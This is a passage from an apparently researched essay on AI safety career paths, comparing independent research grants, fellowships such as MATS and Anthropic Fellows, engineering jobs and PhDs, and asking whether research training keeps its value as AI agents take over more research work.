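| BlueDot, Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000, about $3,200 on average | About 5 days | 1,359 grants |
| BlueDot, Career Transition Grants | $20,000 to $200,000, about $63,000 on average | About 2 weeks | 84 grants |
| Transformative AI Fund (successor to LTFF) | Typically $10,000 to $150,000 | 6 to 8 weeks, currently longer | None published |
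| Falcon Fund, on Manifund | Mostly $25,000 to $150,000 | About a week | 5 grants by late September |
| GTR AI Safety Fund, Berlin | Not published | First reply within 21 days | €50 million planned over 3 to 7 years |
| Lightcone Commons | No set size | About 2 months in the first round | About $45 million expected, mixed recipients |

In late 2024 Bilal Chughtai, a safety researcher who was holding PhD offers, wrote in *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* that funding for independent research had become "significantly harder" to get. Funding was already tight when EA Funds published its *April 2023* (2023) report. At that time the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) had temporarily put on hold about 40% of the grants that met its standard. LTFF made 100 to 200 grants a year through 2024, but its public database lists only 20 for 2025.

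LTFF closed in August 2026. Its outgoing head explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that other funders now make many small grants, and that grants to individuals were legally complicated for the charity hosting the fund. EA Funds, which ran LTFF, started the Transformative AI Fund with about $1 million. LTFF's roughly 820 grants averaged about $43,000. At that size, the new fund could support about two dozen people before raising more money.

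A first grant is probably easier to get now than when Chughtai wrote, mainly because of BlueDot. All but 27 of the 1,276 BlueDot grants Manifund counted at the start of November date from 2026. BlueDot has also become more generous about living costs. Under the older rules in BlueDot Impact's *Rapid grants for BlueDot projects*, it typically did not pay people for their time. But $3,200 won't support anyone for long, and BlueDot cannot send money to some countries, including India and China.

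Recipients of BlueDot's larger grants work full-time, send weekly updates and have regular check-ins, which gives them some of the structure of a job. They return unspent money if they find a full-time job. BlueDot generally does not pay for a master's or PhD, because it thinks a degree is rarely the most direct route. This is a change from Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding*, which BlueDot took over in September and which did pay for graduate study.

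Open grant competitions are hard to win. According to Manifund, a $1 million round by the new platform grantmaking.ai funded 33 of 581 applications, or 6%, although reviewers had endorsed 91. A smaller fund for research on corrigibility (making AI systems accept correction) supported eight of more than 100 applicants. Astral Codex Ten's grants cover many fields, and its *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) lists 42 successful applications out of 654. BlueDot publishes how many grants it makes but not how many people apply.

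Applying to more funders helps less than these rates suggest, because the same people often judge applications to different funders. Oliver Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) describes a platform that saves applicants work by importing their applications from LTFF, Manifund and grantmaking.ai. But one of its evaluators is LTFF's former head, who also runs another AI risk fund and advises LTFF's successor. An applicant who fails to convince a few such people may have few other funders to try.

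Staying independent is harder than starting. Gleave allows five years for becoming a research lead, which on six-month grants would take a first grant and nine renewals. If each renewal has an 80% chance of success, the chance of getting all nine is about 13%. One-year grants would need only four renewals, which raises the chance to about 41%. Savings or other work can cover a gap between grants. One reader of Transformer advised researchers to keep several sources of income, including paid work unrelated to their research, but admitted that this takes time and energy.

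A grant is also less secure than an employment contract. In September 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended a grant to Wentworth, and in October it withdrew the recommendation, citing public statements that it considered contrary to its values. It had already paid him a smaller advance grant.

### Why work outside an institution?

Wentworth's argument rests on his 2021 view that alignment researchers lacked both answers and an agreed way to frame the questions. If he was right, joining an established group means learning a method that may be wrong, and the field needs people who are not committed to its senior researchers' strategies. He compared the field to optics before Newton, when, according to the historian Thomas Kuhn, each writer had to rebuild the subject from its foundations and was fairly free to choose which experiments to rely on.

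The writers Kuhn described had this freedom but spent much of their effort arguing with rival schools, and Wentworth warned that independent researchers must also do a lot of explaining to get funding and useful feedback. He advised them to start by naming the field's most important problems and saying how they would solve them. He thought most people who could do this clearly would get funding, though he was writing when LTFF complained of having too few good projects.

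The guide is for people who already have the technical skills, which Wentworth thought probably meant graduate-level education, though not a PhD. He never went to graduate school, but said his undergraduate courses resembled a doctoral programme. He recommended using knowledge that others in the field lack, and had drawn on systems biology, economics and statistical mechanics. He warned that if an idea needs only programming and some machine learning, the background of most computer science graduates, somebody has probably had it already.

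His premise is also out of date. He described alignment as largely a problem that had not happened yet, involving technology that nobody had invented. Companies and government institutes now test advanced models for misbehaviour, and newcomers can learn useful methods from these organisations. The argument for working independently is still reasonable for theoretical work, where researchers continue to disagree about the basic questions, but it is weaker for experiments.

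### Mentors, feedback and motivation

Gleave agrees that independent researchers escape the bad incentives of universities and companies, but he objects that by default they work alone and without a mentor. Even entrepreneurs, who are unusually good at motivating themselves, are strongly advised to find a co-founder, and he thinks people who believe isolation won't affect them are probably fooling themselves. His minimum is an hour of mentoring every other week, and comments on a document every three months fall far short of that. He allows that a few people learn very quickly on their own.

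The loss is smaller in research where experiments give quick results. Suppose one idea in ten works, and a mentor can rule out half of the bad ones in conversation. A researcher with the mentor then needs 5.5 tests on average to find a good idea, instead of ten. That saves nine days if each test takes two days, as it might in interpretability work on a small model, and more than two years if each takes six months. Gleave likewise expects only a modest loss in mechanistic interpretability and a much larger one where results come slowly or there is nothing to measure.

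This is a problem for Wentworth, because his case for independence is strongest in theoretical research, where feedback is also slowest. He could reply that mentors are less useful there, since a senior researcher with the wrong picture of the problem will reject good ideas along with bad ones. The disagreement then depends on how much to trust experienced people's judgement in a given area. But even in theoretical research, a mentor can catch a faulty proof or recognise an approach that others have already tried.

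### What became of people who tried it

Funders report the most successful cases. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, a fundraising appeal, describes grants that people have made since 2023 with budgets from Manifund. Joseph Bloom had been an independent researcher for six months when he received $25,000 to continue for another six. In that time he released SAE Lens, a software library that became widely used in interpretability, and worked with Google DeepMind on a related project. He now leads work on model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute.

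Rob Long received a $7,200 grant, which let him study AI consciousness for five weeks instead of applying for jobs. He called the money "absolutely clutch". A year later he founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and carried out a welfare evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. But the grantmaker already considered him one of the world's top experts on AI consciousness, with good contacts at AI companies.

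Coefficient Giving's examples include Bryce Cai, who had co-founded a biology software company and received a grant to spend three to six months changing careers. He planned to teach himself through introductory safety projects, but dropped this when SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, offered him an internship that led to a job. Cai estimates that the move would have taken several months longer without the grant. For him, as for Bloom and Long, independence was a short stage before working at an organisation.

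Some people stay independent. Wentworth was still seeking grants in 2026, about seven years after his first, and one commenter on *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* was still an independent alignment researcher at 50. Another commenter described starting alignment research as a hobby alongside a job and looking for full-time funding only after more than a year. This avoided a gap in employment, but the commenter warned that some jobs leave no energy for a second project.

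Accounts from people who gave up are harder to find. *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) describes a four-year attempt to become an alignment researcher. The writer had funding for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020, and called funding the main requirement because it makes everything else possible. They did not blame anyone else, said people in the field had been kind, and urged others to stay in it.

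Such accounts are rare partly because people who stop have little reason to write, while funders and successful researchers have good reasons to tell their stories. This survivorship bias can badly distort the picture. Suppose 100 people try independent research and ten do well. If eight of those ten and three of the other 90 tell their stories, 73% of the accounts will be success stories, even though only 10% of the people succeeded. A reader who reviewed Wentworth's guide had a similar worry and wanted to hear from someone who had started by following it.

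Manifund argues that a few successes can prove the value of its programme, because the best grants achieve far more than the rest. This is a fair argument to make to donors, who share in the results of every grant, but it is less relevant to a researcher, who has only one career. EA Funds expects most early-stage grants to yield "no or modest returns", although a project that achieves little can still help the researcher find a job.

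Funders could measure how often independent research works as a path, since they know whom they paid. BlueDot asks recipients for a report at the end of the grant and may follow up later. No funder seems to have published what became of all the individuals it supported, including those who left the field.

### Working independently without working alone

Independent researchers can find colleagues by working in a shared office. Chughtai mentions offices in London, the Bay Area and Boston. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit, offers grants, typically of $30,000 to $100,000, along with desks and computing power in San Francisco and Berlin. It strongly prefers applicants who will work there in person, and its latest call closed in October 2026. BlueDot is building a campus in San Francisco for more than 200 people. These places are less useful to someone who cannot get a visa or afford the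 rent, and colleagues at a similar stage may not judge a researcher's ideas much better than the researcher can.

Part-time mentoring may be easier to find than Gleave suggests. One of his commenters argued that many experienced researchers are eager to give newcomers half an hour a week, which is Gleave's minimum, judging by how many volunteer as mentors in programmes such as MATS. Another commenter replied that these programmes are short, whereas research taste probably takes years of mentoring to develop. The first commenter thought many mentors would happily continue after a programme ended, but knew of no figures.

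An academic collaborator can provide advice and access to money, since some funders pay only institutions. The data company Mercor has a $5 million safety fund that pays universities, non-profits and certain small companies, and AI Forge, an American government programme, funds projects led by universities. A lone researcher can join these projects only as part of a qualifying team. Alexandra Souly, another of Coefficient Giving's examples, worked with doctoral students during a funded master's degree and co-authored a workshop paper with them before moving to the AI Security Institute.

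AI agents have reduced another disadvantage of working alone. A lone researcher used to need strong engineering skills to build large pieces of software, but agents can now write much of the code and run many of the experiments. Results come sooner, so lacking a mentor is less of a disadvantage in empirical work, but faster results don't help much if the researcher has chosen an unimportant question. *Find funding fast*, a 2026 post about grants and start-ups, makes a similar point about software founders, who still need product taste and marketing skill even though models can code. Agents can also criticise research ideas, but it's unclear how well this replaces an experienced mentor. Heavy use of agents also costs money, and an average Rapid Grant would not cover much of it.

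### When the path has worked

Gleave suggests that people considering independent research should ask whether they already have most of the skills the project needs, whether they have done well before with little supervision, whether they have a research record, and how much time their mentors can give. Bloom, Long and Wentworth would have had good answers to at least some of these questions. Bloom had already worked independently for six months, Long was an established expert, and Wentworth had a broad technical education and had been writing about agency before he left his job.

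Within about a year, Bloom's and Long's projects also gave other people something to use or build on. Bloom's software library let interpretability researchers judge the quality of his work without relying on a grant report. A theorist may need much longer to produce anything comparable, and so needs savings, a patient funder or a paid job in the meantime.

The graduate with a PhD offer for September 2027 probably lacks a research lead's track record and Wentworth's breadth of knowledge. A small empirical project would suit them better than developing a new theory of alignment, especially if a mentor can spare half an hour a week. BlueDot could decide on a grant within days or weeks, which would leave time for about six months of work before term starts.

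## What do fellowships, jobs and other short commitments offer?

The graduate could also spend the months before September in an organised programme, or take a job instead of the PhD. These options range from a thirty-hour course to a permanent engineering job.

### Courses lasting weeks

BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* describes a free 30-hour course for technical people, spread over six days or six weeks. Participants read and write for two or three hours before each session, then spend two hours in an online discussion with about eight others and an expert. The course is long enough to learn what the main safety techniques are, but not to practise them. Graduates can apply for a "project sprint", in which an expert helps them produce a first piece of research.

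ARENA, a five-week course in London, teaches practical skills. Participants build small models, study how they work internally, design tests for larger ones and finish with a project of their own. ARENA received 571 applications for the May and June 2026 course and made 30 or 35 offers (its report gives both numbers), accepting 5% or 6% of applicants. The 26 people who finished estimated that learning the same material alone would have taken them 9.6 weeks on average. One said the main benefit was structure and motivation rather than speed. ARENA is not for beginners, and twelve of the 26 already had a doctorate or were working on one.

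Some courses are shorter or less disruptive. ML4Good runs camps of about nine days for around 20 people, who pay for their own travel. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* describes a 14-week part-time programme for people who cannot leave a job, a degree or their family.

### Fellowships lasting months

Fellows work with their mentor on a project that should end in a paper or something similar. MATS paid $5,000 a month for ten weeks in the cohort that ended on 4 December. The next cohort starts in January, lasts twelve weeks and pays $6,400 a month. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, about 80% of fellows who apply for an extension of six to twelve months get one, so a fellow can do up to fifteen months of paid research.

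Anthropic began its fellowship as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, and more than 200 have now taken part. Anthropic's researchers propose projects, and fellows choose among them and help shape them. The stipend is roughly $67,000 over four months, well above what an American doctoral student receives in a year. Anthropic does not sponsor visas for fellows, who must already have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada. MATS, by contrast, arranges visas for fellows who come to Berkeley.

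| Programme | Length | Pay | Places | Mentoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot, technical course | 30 hours | None, free to attend | Many groups of about 8 | Expert leads each discussion |
| ARENA | 5 weeks | Housing | 5% to 6% of applicants | Teaching assistants |
| MATS | 12 weeks, often extended | $1,600 a week, plus housing, travel and weekday meals | About 120 offers to 2,200 applicants (5%) in summer 2026 | At least an hour a week with a mentor, plus a research manager |
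| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months, can be extended | $3,850 a week | Over 200 since early 2025, acceptance rate not given | Anthropic researcher |

Both fellowships also pay for computing power, about $15,000 a month at Anthropic and up to $16,000 for technical projects at MATS. Fellows are therefore less likely to have to drop experiments for lack of computing power, as Wehner did during his PhD.

Similar programmes include Astra in Berkeley and LASR Labs in London. *Inside Pivotal*, by Pivotal Research and BlueDot Impact, describes a funded nine-week fellowship, also in London. Funded programmes like these commonly accept 1% to 5% of applicants. SPAR, which is remote, part-time and unpaid, can take many more people, and accepted about 300 in one round.

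The graduate has missed the deadlines for the January cohorts of MATS and Anthropic. MATS accepted applications until 18 January for its summer 2026 fellowship, which ran from June to August. If MATS keeps the same calendar in 2027, the graduate could apply next month and finish before the doctorate begins.

### Assistantships and engineering jobs

Research assistants join a project led by a professor or an institute, usually for a few months to two years. Pay and supervision depend on the host, and nobody seems to collect figures on what assistants do next. An assistantship is one of the trials that Gleave suggests before a PhD.

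Research engineers write the code, run the experiments and build the tools that a research team needs. In its career review, 80,000 Hours told strong software engineers that they could apply for such jobs straight away, even without a background in machine learning. These jobs pay much more than a doctorate and have no fixed end date.

These jobs are hard to get even though teams are growing quickly. In January 2026, Ryan Kidd of MATS said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year, and that he believed one manager there had 18 people reporting to them. Teams like this, he explained, need recruits who can soon manage others, and many people who have done only "moderate re-skilling" don't meet that standard. Managers therefore complain that they can't find anyone to hire, while applicants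 complain that they can't find jobs. An engineer who is hired may also receive less guidance than a fellow, since half an hour a week with each of 18 people would take nine hours of the manager's time.

### What participants did next

MATS has published more about its former fellows than most programmes. In early to mid 2024, it surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) responded. Of these, 49% had a job or internship in AI alignment or control, and 29% were doing alignment research independently.

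Of the alumni who replied, 78% were still doing safety research, but many did not reply. The true share among all the alumni surveyed could be anywhere from about 36%, if everyone who did not reply had left the field, to about 90%, if they had all stayed.

MATS also followed up with the 36 participants in its spring 2024 four-month extension about five months afterwards, and 18 replied. Of these, 61% were working full-time on AI safety, 33% were doing independent research, 22% were in PhD programmes and 17% (three people) had no post. Most participants had hoped to join a leading AI company, but this seemed harder than getting into a PhD programme. MATS found no clear case of someone who planned to join such a company and succeeded, though one person did join one in a job unrelated to safety.

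Results may have improved since then. In its announcement for winter 2027, MATS reports that 75% of alumni who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security, but doesn't explain how it counted them. In 2024 it said it was looking up where each person worked, which would avoid the problem of missing answers. LASR Labs reports 90% for its alumni.

More than 35% of fellows from Anthropic's past cohorts joined the company to work full-time on safety, and over 65% of all its fellows have published work from the fellowship. Anthropic knows whom it hired, so it doesn't need a survey for the first figure. But it doesn't report how long after the fellowship it counted hires, or how many of the other fellows started a PhD or found no job. Its fellows also have an advantage over the 2024 MATS participants, because they spend four months working with people who can recommend them to the company.

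BlueDot Impact gives the least clear figure. It advertises that 25% of graduates find "impactful roles" within six months of a course, but doesn't define the term. It also says that "100s" of the more than 10,000 people it has trained now work on making AI go well. That is less than a tenth, so the 25% must refer to a smaller group of graduates or a broader range of jobs.

### How much of this did the programmes cause?

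Six of ARENA's 26 participants in 2026 (23%) finished the course with confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety. All six had received their offers before the course began, so ARENA played no part in them, and 23% would be misleading as a placement rate. Most of the eight people who had offers at the end of an earlier ARENA course had also arrived with them. ARENA more plausibly helped two other participants in 2026, who were being considered for jobs as a direct result of attending.

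Selection has the same effect on whether people find jobs after a programme, though it is harder to see there. Anthropic chooses fellows through reference checks, technical tests, interviews and research discussions. Someone who passes these would have a good chance of getting a safety job without the fellowship. MATS turns away about 95% of applicants, so its alumni would probably do better than most people even if the fellowship taught them nothing.

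Participants' guesses about what they would have done otherwise give some evidence of a fellowship's effect. When MATS asked fellows in winter 2023–24, allowing more than one answer, 24% said they might have done independent alignment research without a mentor and 21% said they might have worked at a technology company outside alignment. In the 2024 alumni survey, 78% thought a publication of theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, so the program's effect on publications remains quite uncertain.

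Respondents to a later MATS survey, from the third quarter of 2025, said how the fellowship had helped them. They mentioned better skills 32 times, a stronger résumé 30 times, professional contacts 24 times and a mentor's reference 21 times. As with a PhD, the stronger résumé may be worth more to the applicant than to AI safety. MATS treats the survey results as an upper limit on the fellowship's effect, because successful alumni are more likely to reply.

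As with PhDs, a fairer test would compare applicants who only just got in with those who only just missed out. MATS has suitable data, because it put about 63 people on a waiting list in summer 2026, and many of them were probably as good as some who got in, given how imprecise its selection process is. MATS (2026) analysed five rounds of applications and found that the information in an application explained at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings. Scores on a timed coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did.

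One cohort would be too small to estimate the difference precisely. Suppose that two years later 75% of the last 63 people admitted had safety jobs, compared with 60% of the 63 people on the waiting list. The true difference could be anywhere from roughly zero to 31 percentage points. Combining three cohorts of this size with the same percentages would narrow the range to about 6 to 24 points.

Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. The data MATS used for its analysis include applications, mentors' ratings and alumni publications, but apparently nothing about the later careers of people it rejected. In an older comment, Kidd agreed that an independent study would be better than an internal one, and wrote that many rejected applicants were already very capable researchers or engineers. Some of them will have joined another fellowship, so the comparison would show how much MATS adds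 over the next best option, not how much fellowships help in general. That would be more useful to an applicant deciding whether to accept a place.

### A three-month plan and work outside research

Some people can skip both the fellowship and the degree. Matt Beard's *How to get into AI safety in 3 months* (2026) sets out the advice Beard most often gives as a career adviser at 80,000 Hours. He thinks people from many backgrounds can make the move in three months if they are efficient and driven. His plan has six parts:

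1. Spend a few dozen hours on essential reading, at perhaps half an hour a day, until you can discuss the main problems with someone in the field for 30 minutes.
2. Find out what you are good at through a "ladder of cheap tests", starting with projects that take a weekend or a few evenings.
3. Apply for fellowships and jobs, with about 25% of applications going to dream jobs, 50% to your main target and the rest to safer jobs that build skills.
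4. Talk to people in the field, and visit or move to a city such as London, San Francisco or Washington if you can.
5. If nobody makes an offer, practise specific skills and build a portfolio of projects.
6. Publish your work so that employers can see it and other people can criticise it early.

Beard says that almost everyone he advised who found work in AI safety followed these steps. He doesn't say how many people followed them and didn't find work, so the success rate is unknown. He also warns that people without relevant experience may first need to spend a year in an ordinary job, such as software engineering, communications or working for a member of Congress. For them the whole move takes well over a year.

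The plan is most convincing for jobs outside research. Todd told Qureshi that many organisations surveyed by 80,000 Hours say they are short of people for operations, including management, accounting, recruitment and finding offices. They also need people who can deal with the media, and demand is high in policy and government. Todd's estimate of a couple of months is plausible for someone who has run an office or a press team elsewhere, because they can use those skills immediately, but less so for a new graduate who has done neither. Todd suggests asking people at an organisation what to do over the next three months to become the best candidate for a particular role.

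Beard says generalists have fewer fellowships open to them than researchers do, so he advises them to apply directly for operations jobs. A useful side project can also get an employer's attention. 80,000 Hours recently hired a man named Luca after noticing a careers platform he had built for people in AI safety, although he still had to complete several rounds of assessment.

The graduate with the PhD offer mainly has to decide whether they want to do research at all, since the degree would add little in most of these jobs.

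### Few places and short posts

Competition for fellowships has increased. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 878 applications for its seventh cohort and 2,210 for its tenth. Kidd once put the acceptance rate at about 15%, compared with about 5% in summer 2026. Applying to several programmes improves an applicant's chances. If five programmes each accepted 5% of applicants at random, someone who applied to all of them would have a 23% chance of at least one place. But the strongest applicants receive several offers, so everyone else's chance is lower.

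People who are rejected can apply again, though. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that mentors put 15.2% of returning applicants on their lists of candidates, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. People who have improved since their first attempt may be more likely to reapply, so reapplying may not by itself raise anyone's chances that much.

Fellows still have to find their next position afterwards. One respondent to the 2024 MATS survey had been applying for safety jobs "for years now" and found short grants too stressful. Among about 650 current and former participants in nine programmes, roughly one in nine had gone on to another fellowship. This can be reasonable, since two fellowships may take only six months and some people need that long to change careers. It becomes a problem when each one leaves the person no closer to a lasting job.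 MATS found that the people without work after its 2024 extension often had no backup plan or lacked technical skills or research experience.

The longer extensions that MATS now offers reduce this insecurity. A fellow who stays for a year can finish a paper and apply for jobs while still being paid, but one on a ten-week programme has to start applying almost as soon as the research begins.

### Can a short post teach research taste?

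A twelve-week fellowship with an hour of mentoring a week provides twice the weekly minimum that Gleave thinks most people need, but only about 12 hours in total. Gleave's minimum would add up to 130 hours over a five-year PhD. The fellowship ends too soon, because three months is rarely long enough to find out that a research idea doesn't work.

Some mentors keep working with fellows after the programme ends. One MATS alumnus had been in "continuous productive research dialogue" with a mentor for almost two years, and LASR Labs reports that many of its alumni have kept working with their supervisors. In the 2024 MATS survey, 54% of alumni said they had met a mentor or adviser through the programme, but there seems to be no count of how many were still in regular contact a year later. Even during the official extension, mentors usually have less time for fellows than they did during the main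 programme, although research managers partly make up for this.

Engineering jobs last longer but may not give people much practice in choosing problems. In *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, Wehner points out that engineers can still move gradually into research. Whether that works depends on the team, because engineers get some of the same practice as doctoral students only if they help decide which experiments to run, rather than just building what others have designed.

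Someone who takes a fellowship can also miss out on engineering experience. One MATS participant thought they might have become a better engineer by staying in their machine learning job, where the technical problems were harder. An aspiring research engineer might therefore prefer a demanding job outside AI safety to a fellowship, at least if the job is easier to get.

Kidd, who runs MATS, told The Cognitive Revolution that people who arrive there with research experience do much better on average, and that many people should stay in academia and get a PhD.

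### A trial before a PhD

Wehner recommends trying an internship, fellowship or job before a PhD, because what people learn from it can still affect whether they enrol and which programme they choose. One commenter disagreed with much of his post and called a PhD the easiest research funding to get, but agreed on this point. He or she thought an ordinary job was a very good way to find out whether one really wants to do research or just doesn't want to leave university.

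A trial is useful only if it includes the part of a PhD that the person is unsure about. A fellow who takes a project proposed by a mentor learns mostly about carrying out research. A good paper from such a project is evidence that the person could become a strong research engineer, but weaker evidence that they could lead research. Someone considering a PhD because they want to lead research should try to spend part of the fellowship testing their own ideas.

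A PhD makes more sense if the fellow keeps finding questions they want to pursue, their mentor thinks their judgement is improving, and their best idea needs years of work. One MATS alumnus returned to a PhD at Imperial College London to turn an idea from the fellowship into a doctoral project. A PhD makes less sense if the fellow enjoyed running experiments but was happy for somebody else to choose them, or if a strong safety team offers a job with good mentoring. Another MATS alumnus paused a PhD to join a safety team at Anthropic.

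Disliking a research fellowship probably tells someone more than enjoying it would about whether they are suited to a PhD. Suppose half of the people considering a PhD are suited to one, and 80% of suited people enjoy a fellowship, compared with 40% of the others. Enjoying the fellowship then raises the chance that someone is suited from 50% to 67%, while not enjoying it lowers the chance to 25%. It still matters whether the person disliked research itself or something that a different supervisor or topic would change.

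A fellowship rejection should count for much less, because programmes reject most applicants, including many good ones, and the graduate already has an offer from people who judged their research potential.

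## Is research training still worth having as AI does more research?

Research training can lose value long before AGI arrives. A student who learns to write training code in 2027 may find by 2029 that AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, write it better and at little cost. Training can also gain value if agents let someone with good judgement get far more done. Whether it gains or loses value overall depends on which parts of research AI takes over first.

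### What the companies' figures measure

When OpenAI's researchers gave agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents finished 46% without anyone stepping in in October 2026, up from 23% in March (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

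These are percentages of the tasks researchers chose to delegate, so they don't mean agents do 46% of OpenAI's research. The mix of tasks also changed between March and October. Researchers may have become better at picking tasks that suit agents, which would raise the success rate even if the agents had not improved.

Anthropic instead estimates how much of its research and development AI leads, meaning that AI completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Its model Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. Soni (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Claude also collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously. Some of the ratings come from Claude. Anthropic weights tasks by the time people would spend on them, so ten minutes spent choosing the right experiment count for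 much less than a day spent building it, even if the choice matters more.

The trend is steep. Todd extrapolated from it that Claude would lead most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027, before the graduate's PhD would begin. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Todd's post in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI). A few months of data are weak evidence for the mid-2027 date.

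METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, spent 11 weeks on an outside assessment of Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

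### How good is AI at choosing what to do?

AI agents contribute least to the decisions that research leads make. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sorts the output of the company's agents into six phases of AI research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Use of agents grew in every phase between January and August, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the total.

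OpenAI researchers interviewed for the company's November report still complained about agents' judgement. They said people had come up with the ideas they discussed from the development of the model GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own edge in ideas would last.

Anthropic has tested judgement on a smaller scale by showing models real research sessions up to the point just before the researcher took a wrong turn, then comparing the model's next step with the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the better step 51% of the time in November 2025, and the later Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time, according to BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* dates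 the second result to April 2026.

This test favours the model because it only uses sessions in which the human had gone wrong. A researcher who makes a bad choice one time in ten could lose most of these comparisons and still have better judgement overall. Anthropic also cautions that Claude has not yet shown that it can judge which problems matter most. But the score rose by 13 percentage points in about five months, and a student who starts in 2027 needs human judgement to stay scarce until at least 2033.

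### Sohl-Dickstein's advice

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a research scientist at Anthropic who has done a PhD and a postdoc, thinks researchers should already be planning for much more capable AI. He argued this in an August 2025 talk, *Advice for a (young) investigator*, and gave the talk again in April 2026 at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICLR.

A conversation with a graduate student prompted Sohl-Dickstein's talk. The student expected AGI in about three years, but also planned to finish a PhD in another couple of years, get a postdoc, and then see what faculty positions were available. Sohl-Dickstein objected that people who believe such a forecast over beers should also use it when they plan their lives.

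The student had already done much of the PhD, so the story is mainly a warning about the postdoc and the faculty search. Sohl-Dickstein advises his audience on which projects to choose and how much risk to take, and does not tell them to avoid graduate school.

His main worry is that someone will work hard for two years on a project that AI could do in three days by the time they finish. A person who waited would get the result only three days later and would have two years free for other work. But if AI didn't improve that quickly, the person who waited would finish after four years instead of two. Waiting also does more harm when others need the result early. A flaw in a safety test that companies already use is worth finding now, even if AI could find it in an afternoon in 2029.

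Sohl-Dickstein suggests asking whether a project will matter when it is finished, rather than whether it would matter today. He also asks whether it will survive increases in computing power and AI ability. Researchers once spent whole careers designing features by hand to help computers recognise images, and larger models made that work irrelevant. He expects more lasting value from foundational data sets, experiments that are hard to repeat, and work that sets the questions or methods other researchers adopt.

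Wehner recommended benchmarks to academics because this work needs little computing power. But a doctoral student would have to design one that models don't outgrow within a year or two, which can be hard. Researchers reported superhuman results on parts of BIG-bench, a large collaborative set of tests for language models, before its organisers, who included Sohl-Dickstein, had published their paper.

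He thinks the question people most neglect is how many others are doing the same thing. If everyone who hears about a project agrees it is a good idea, ten other people are probably working on it, so he prefers projects whose importance takes a few minutes to explain. He also considers how soon a project will show a first sign of success or failure, and how much of the work he could reuse if it failed.

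Some of this advice is hard to follow in a PhD. Sohl-Dickstein thinks rapid progress favours targeted projects in fairly large collaborations over open-ended exploration, a conclusion he finds "horrifying" but probably correct. But a doctoral thesis has to show what one student can do, and Gleave values the PhD partly because it leaves time to explore.

His advice on risk could support either choice. He argues that if AI may disrupt every career, a cautious path is less safe than it looks, so people should pursue what they most want and what could turn out best. That could mean a PhD for someone who badly wants to lead research, but probably not for someone who chose one because it seemed secure.

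Sohl-Dickstein also expects the top few percent of people in a field to be in extremely high demand for a period, because AI lets them work on a much larger scale, before demand drops to almost nothing. Training that brings someone into this group in time could be very valuable. He gave no dates for the period, but in the same talk he expected AI to be capable of researchers' intellectual work in roughly two to five years, or between 2027 and 2030. On that schedule, the graduate would benefit only by becoming exceptional well before finishing the degree in 2033.

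### Two defences of the PhD

Phillip Isola, who runs a research group at MIT, answered students' worries in *On the Value of Doing a PhD in the Age of AI* (September 2026). He was writing for people starting PhDs in AI generally, and he thinks this is one of the most exciting times to begin one.

Isola says that researchers who work in public arguably have more influence on the future than those who work in secret. METR's redacted assessment shows how much companies keep to themselves, so there is a need for research that anyone can read and check. But publishing gives a student influence only if somebody uses the result, which Wehner thinks rarely happens outside academia.

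Isola tells students who fear that AI will do their work better next year that next year's AI may depend on the work they do now. For someone worried about AI risk, this is an uncomfortable reason to work on making models more capable. It is a better reason to work on safety methods, which people and AI systems can build on later. It also weakens the case for waiting two years for a project to become easy, because if everyone waited, the tools might arrive late.

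Isola also thinks a five-year commitment is less rigid than it sounds. A doctoral student's job is to look for the frontier of knowledge, so the student can change direction when the frontier moves. Students can do this only if their supervisor allows it, and some have less freedom than an independent researcher or an engineer on a flexible team.

He expects people to need almost as many hours to become experts as they do now, because the limit is the human brain rather than the technology. This is a reason to learn a subject deeply, but it also means a late starter cannot catch up quickly. If AI safety most needs experts in 2029, someone who begins in 2027 will be about two years into their training by then.

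Jonathan Chu's *In an AI era, PhDs will be more important than ever* (2026), a response to a warning to PhD students that Sohl-Dickstein had posted online, argues that human oversight of AI depends on PhDs. Many proposals for managing AI's risks rely on keeping "humans in the loop" to supervise its decisions. Chu argues that in a society without PhDs, those humans would fall further behind the research frontier until they could no longer correct AI's mistakes or its poor decisions about what to study. Policymakers and companies would then greatly value experts with a reputation for sound judgement.

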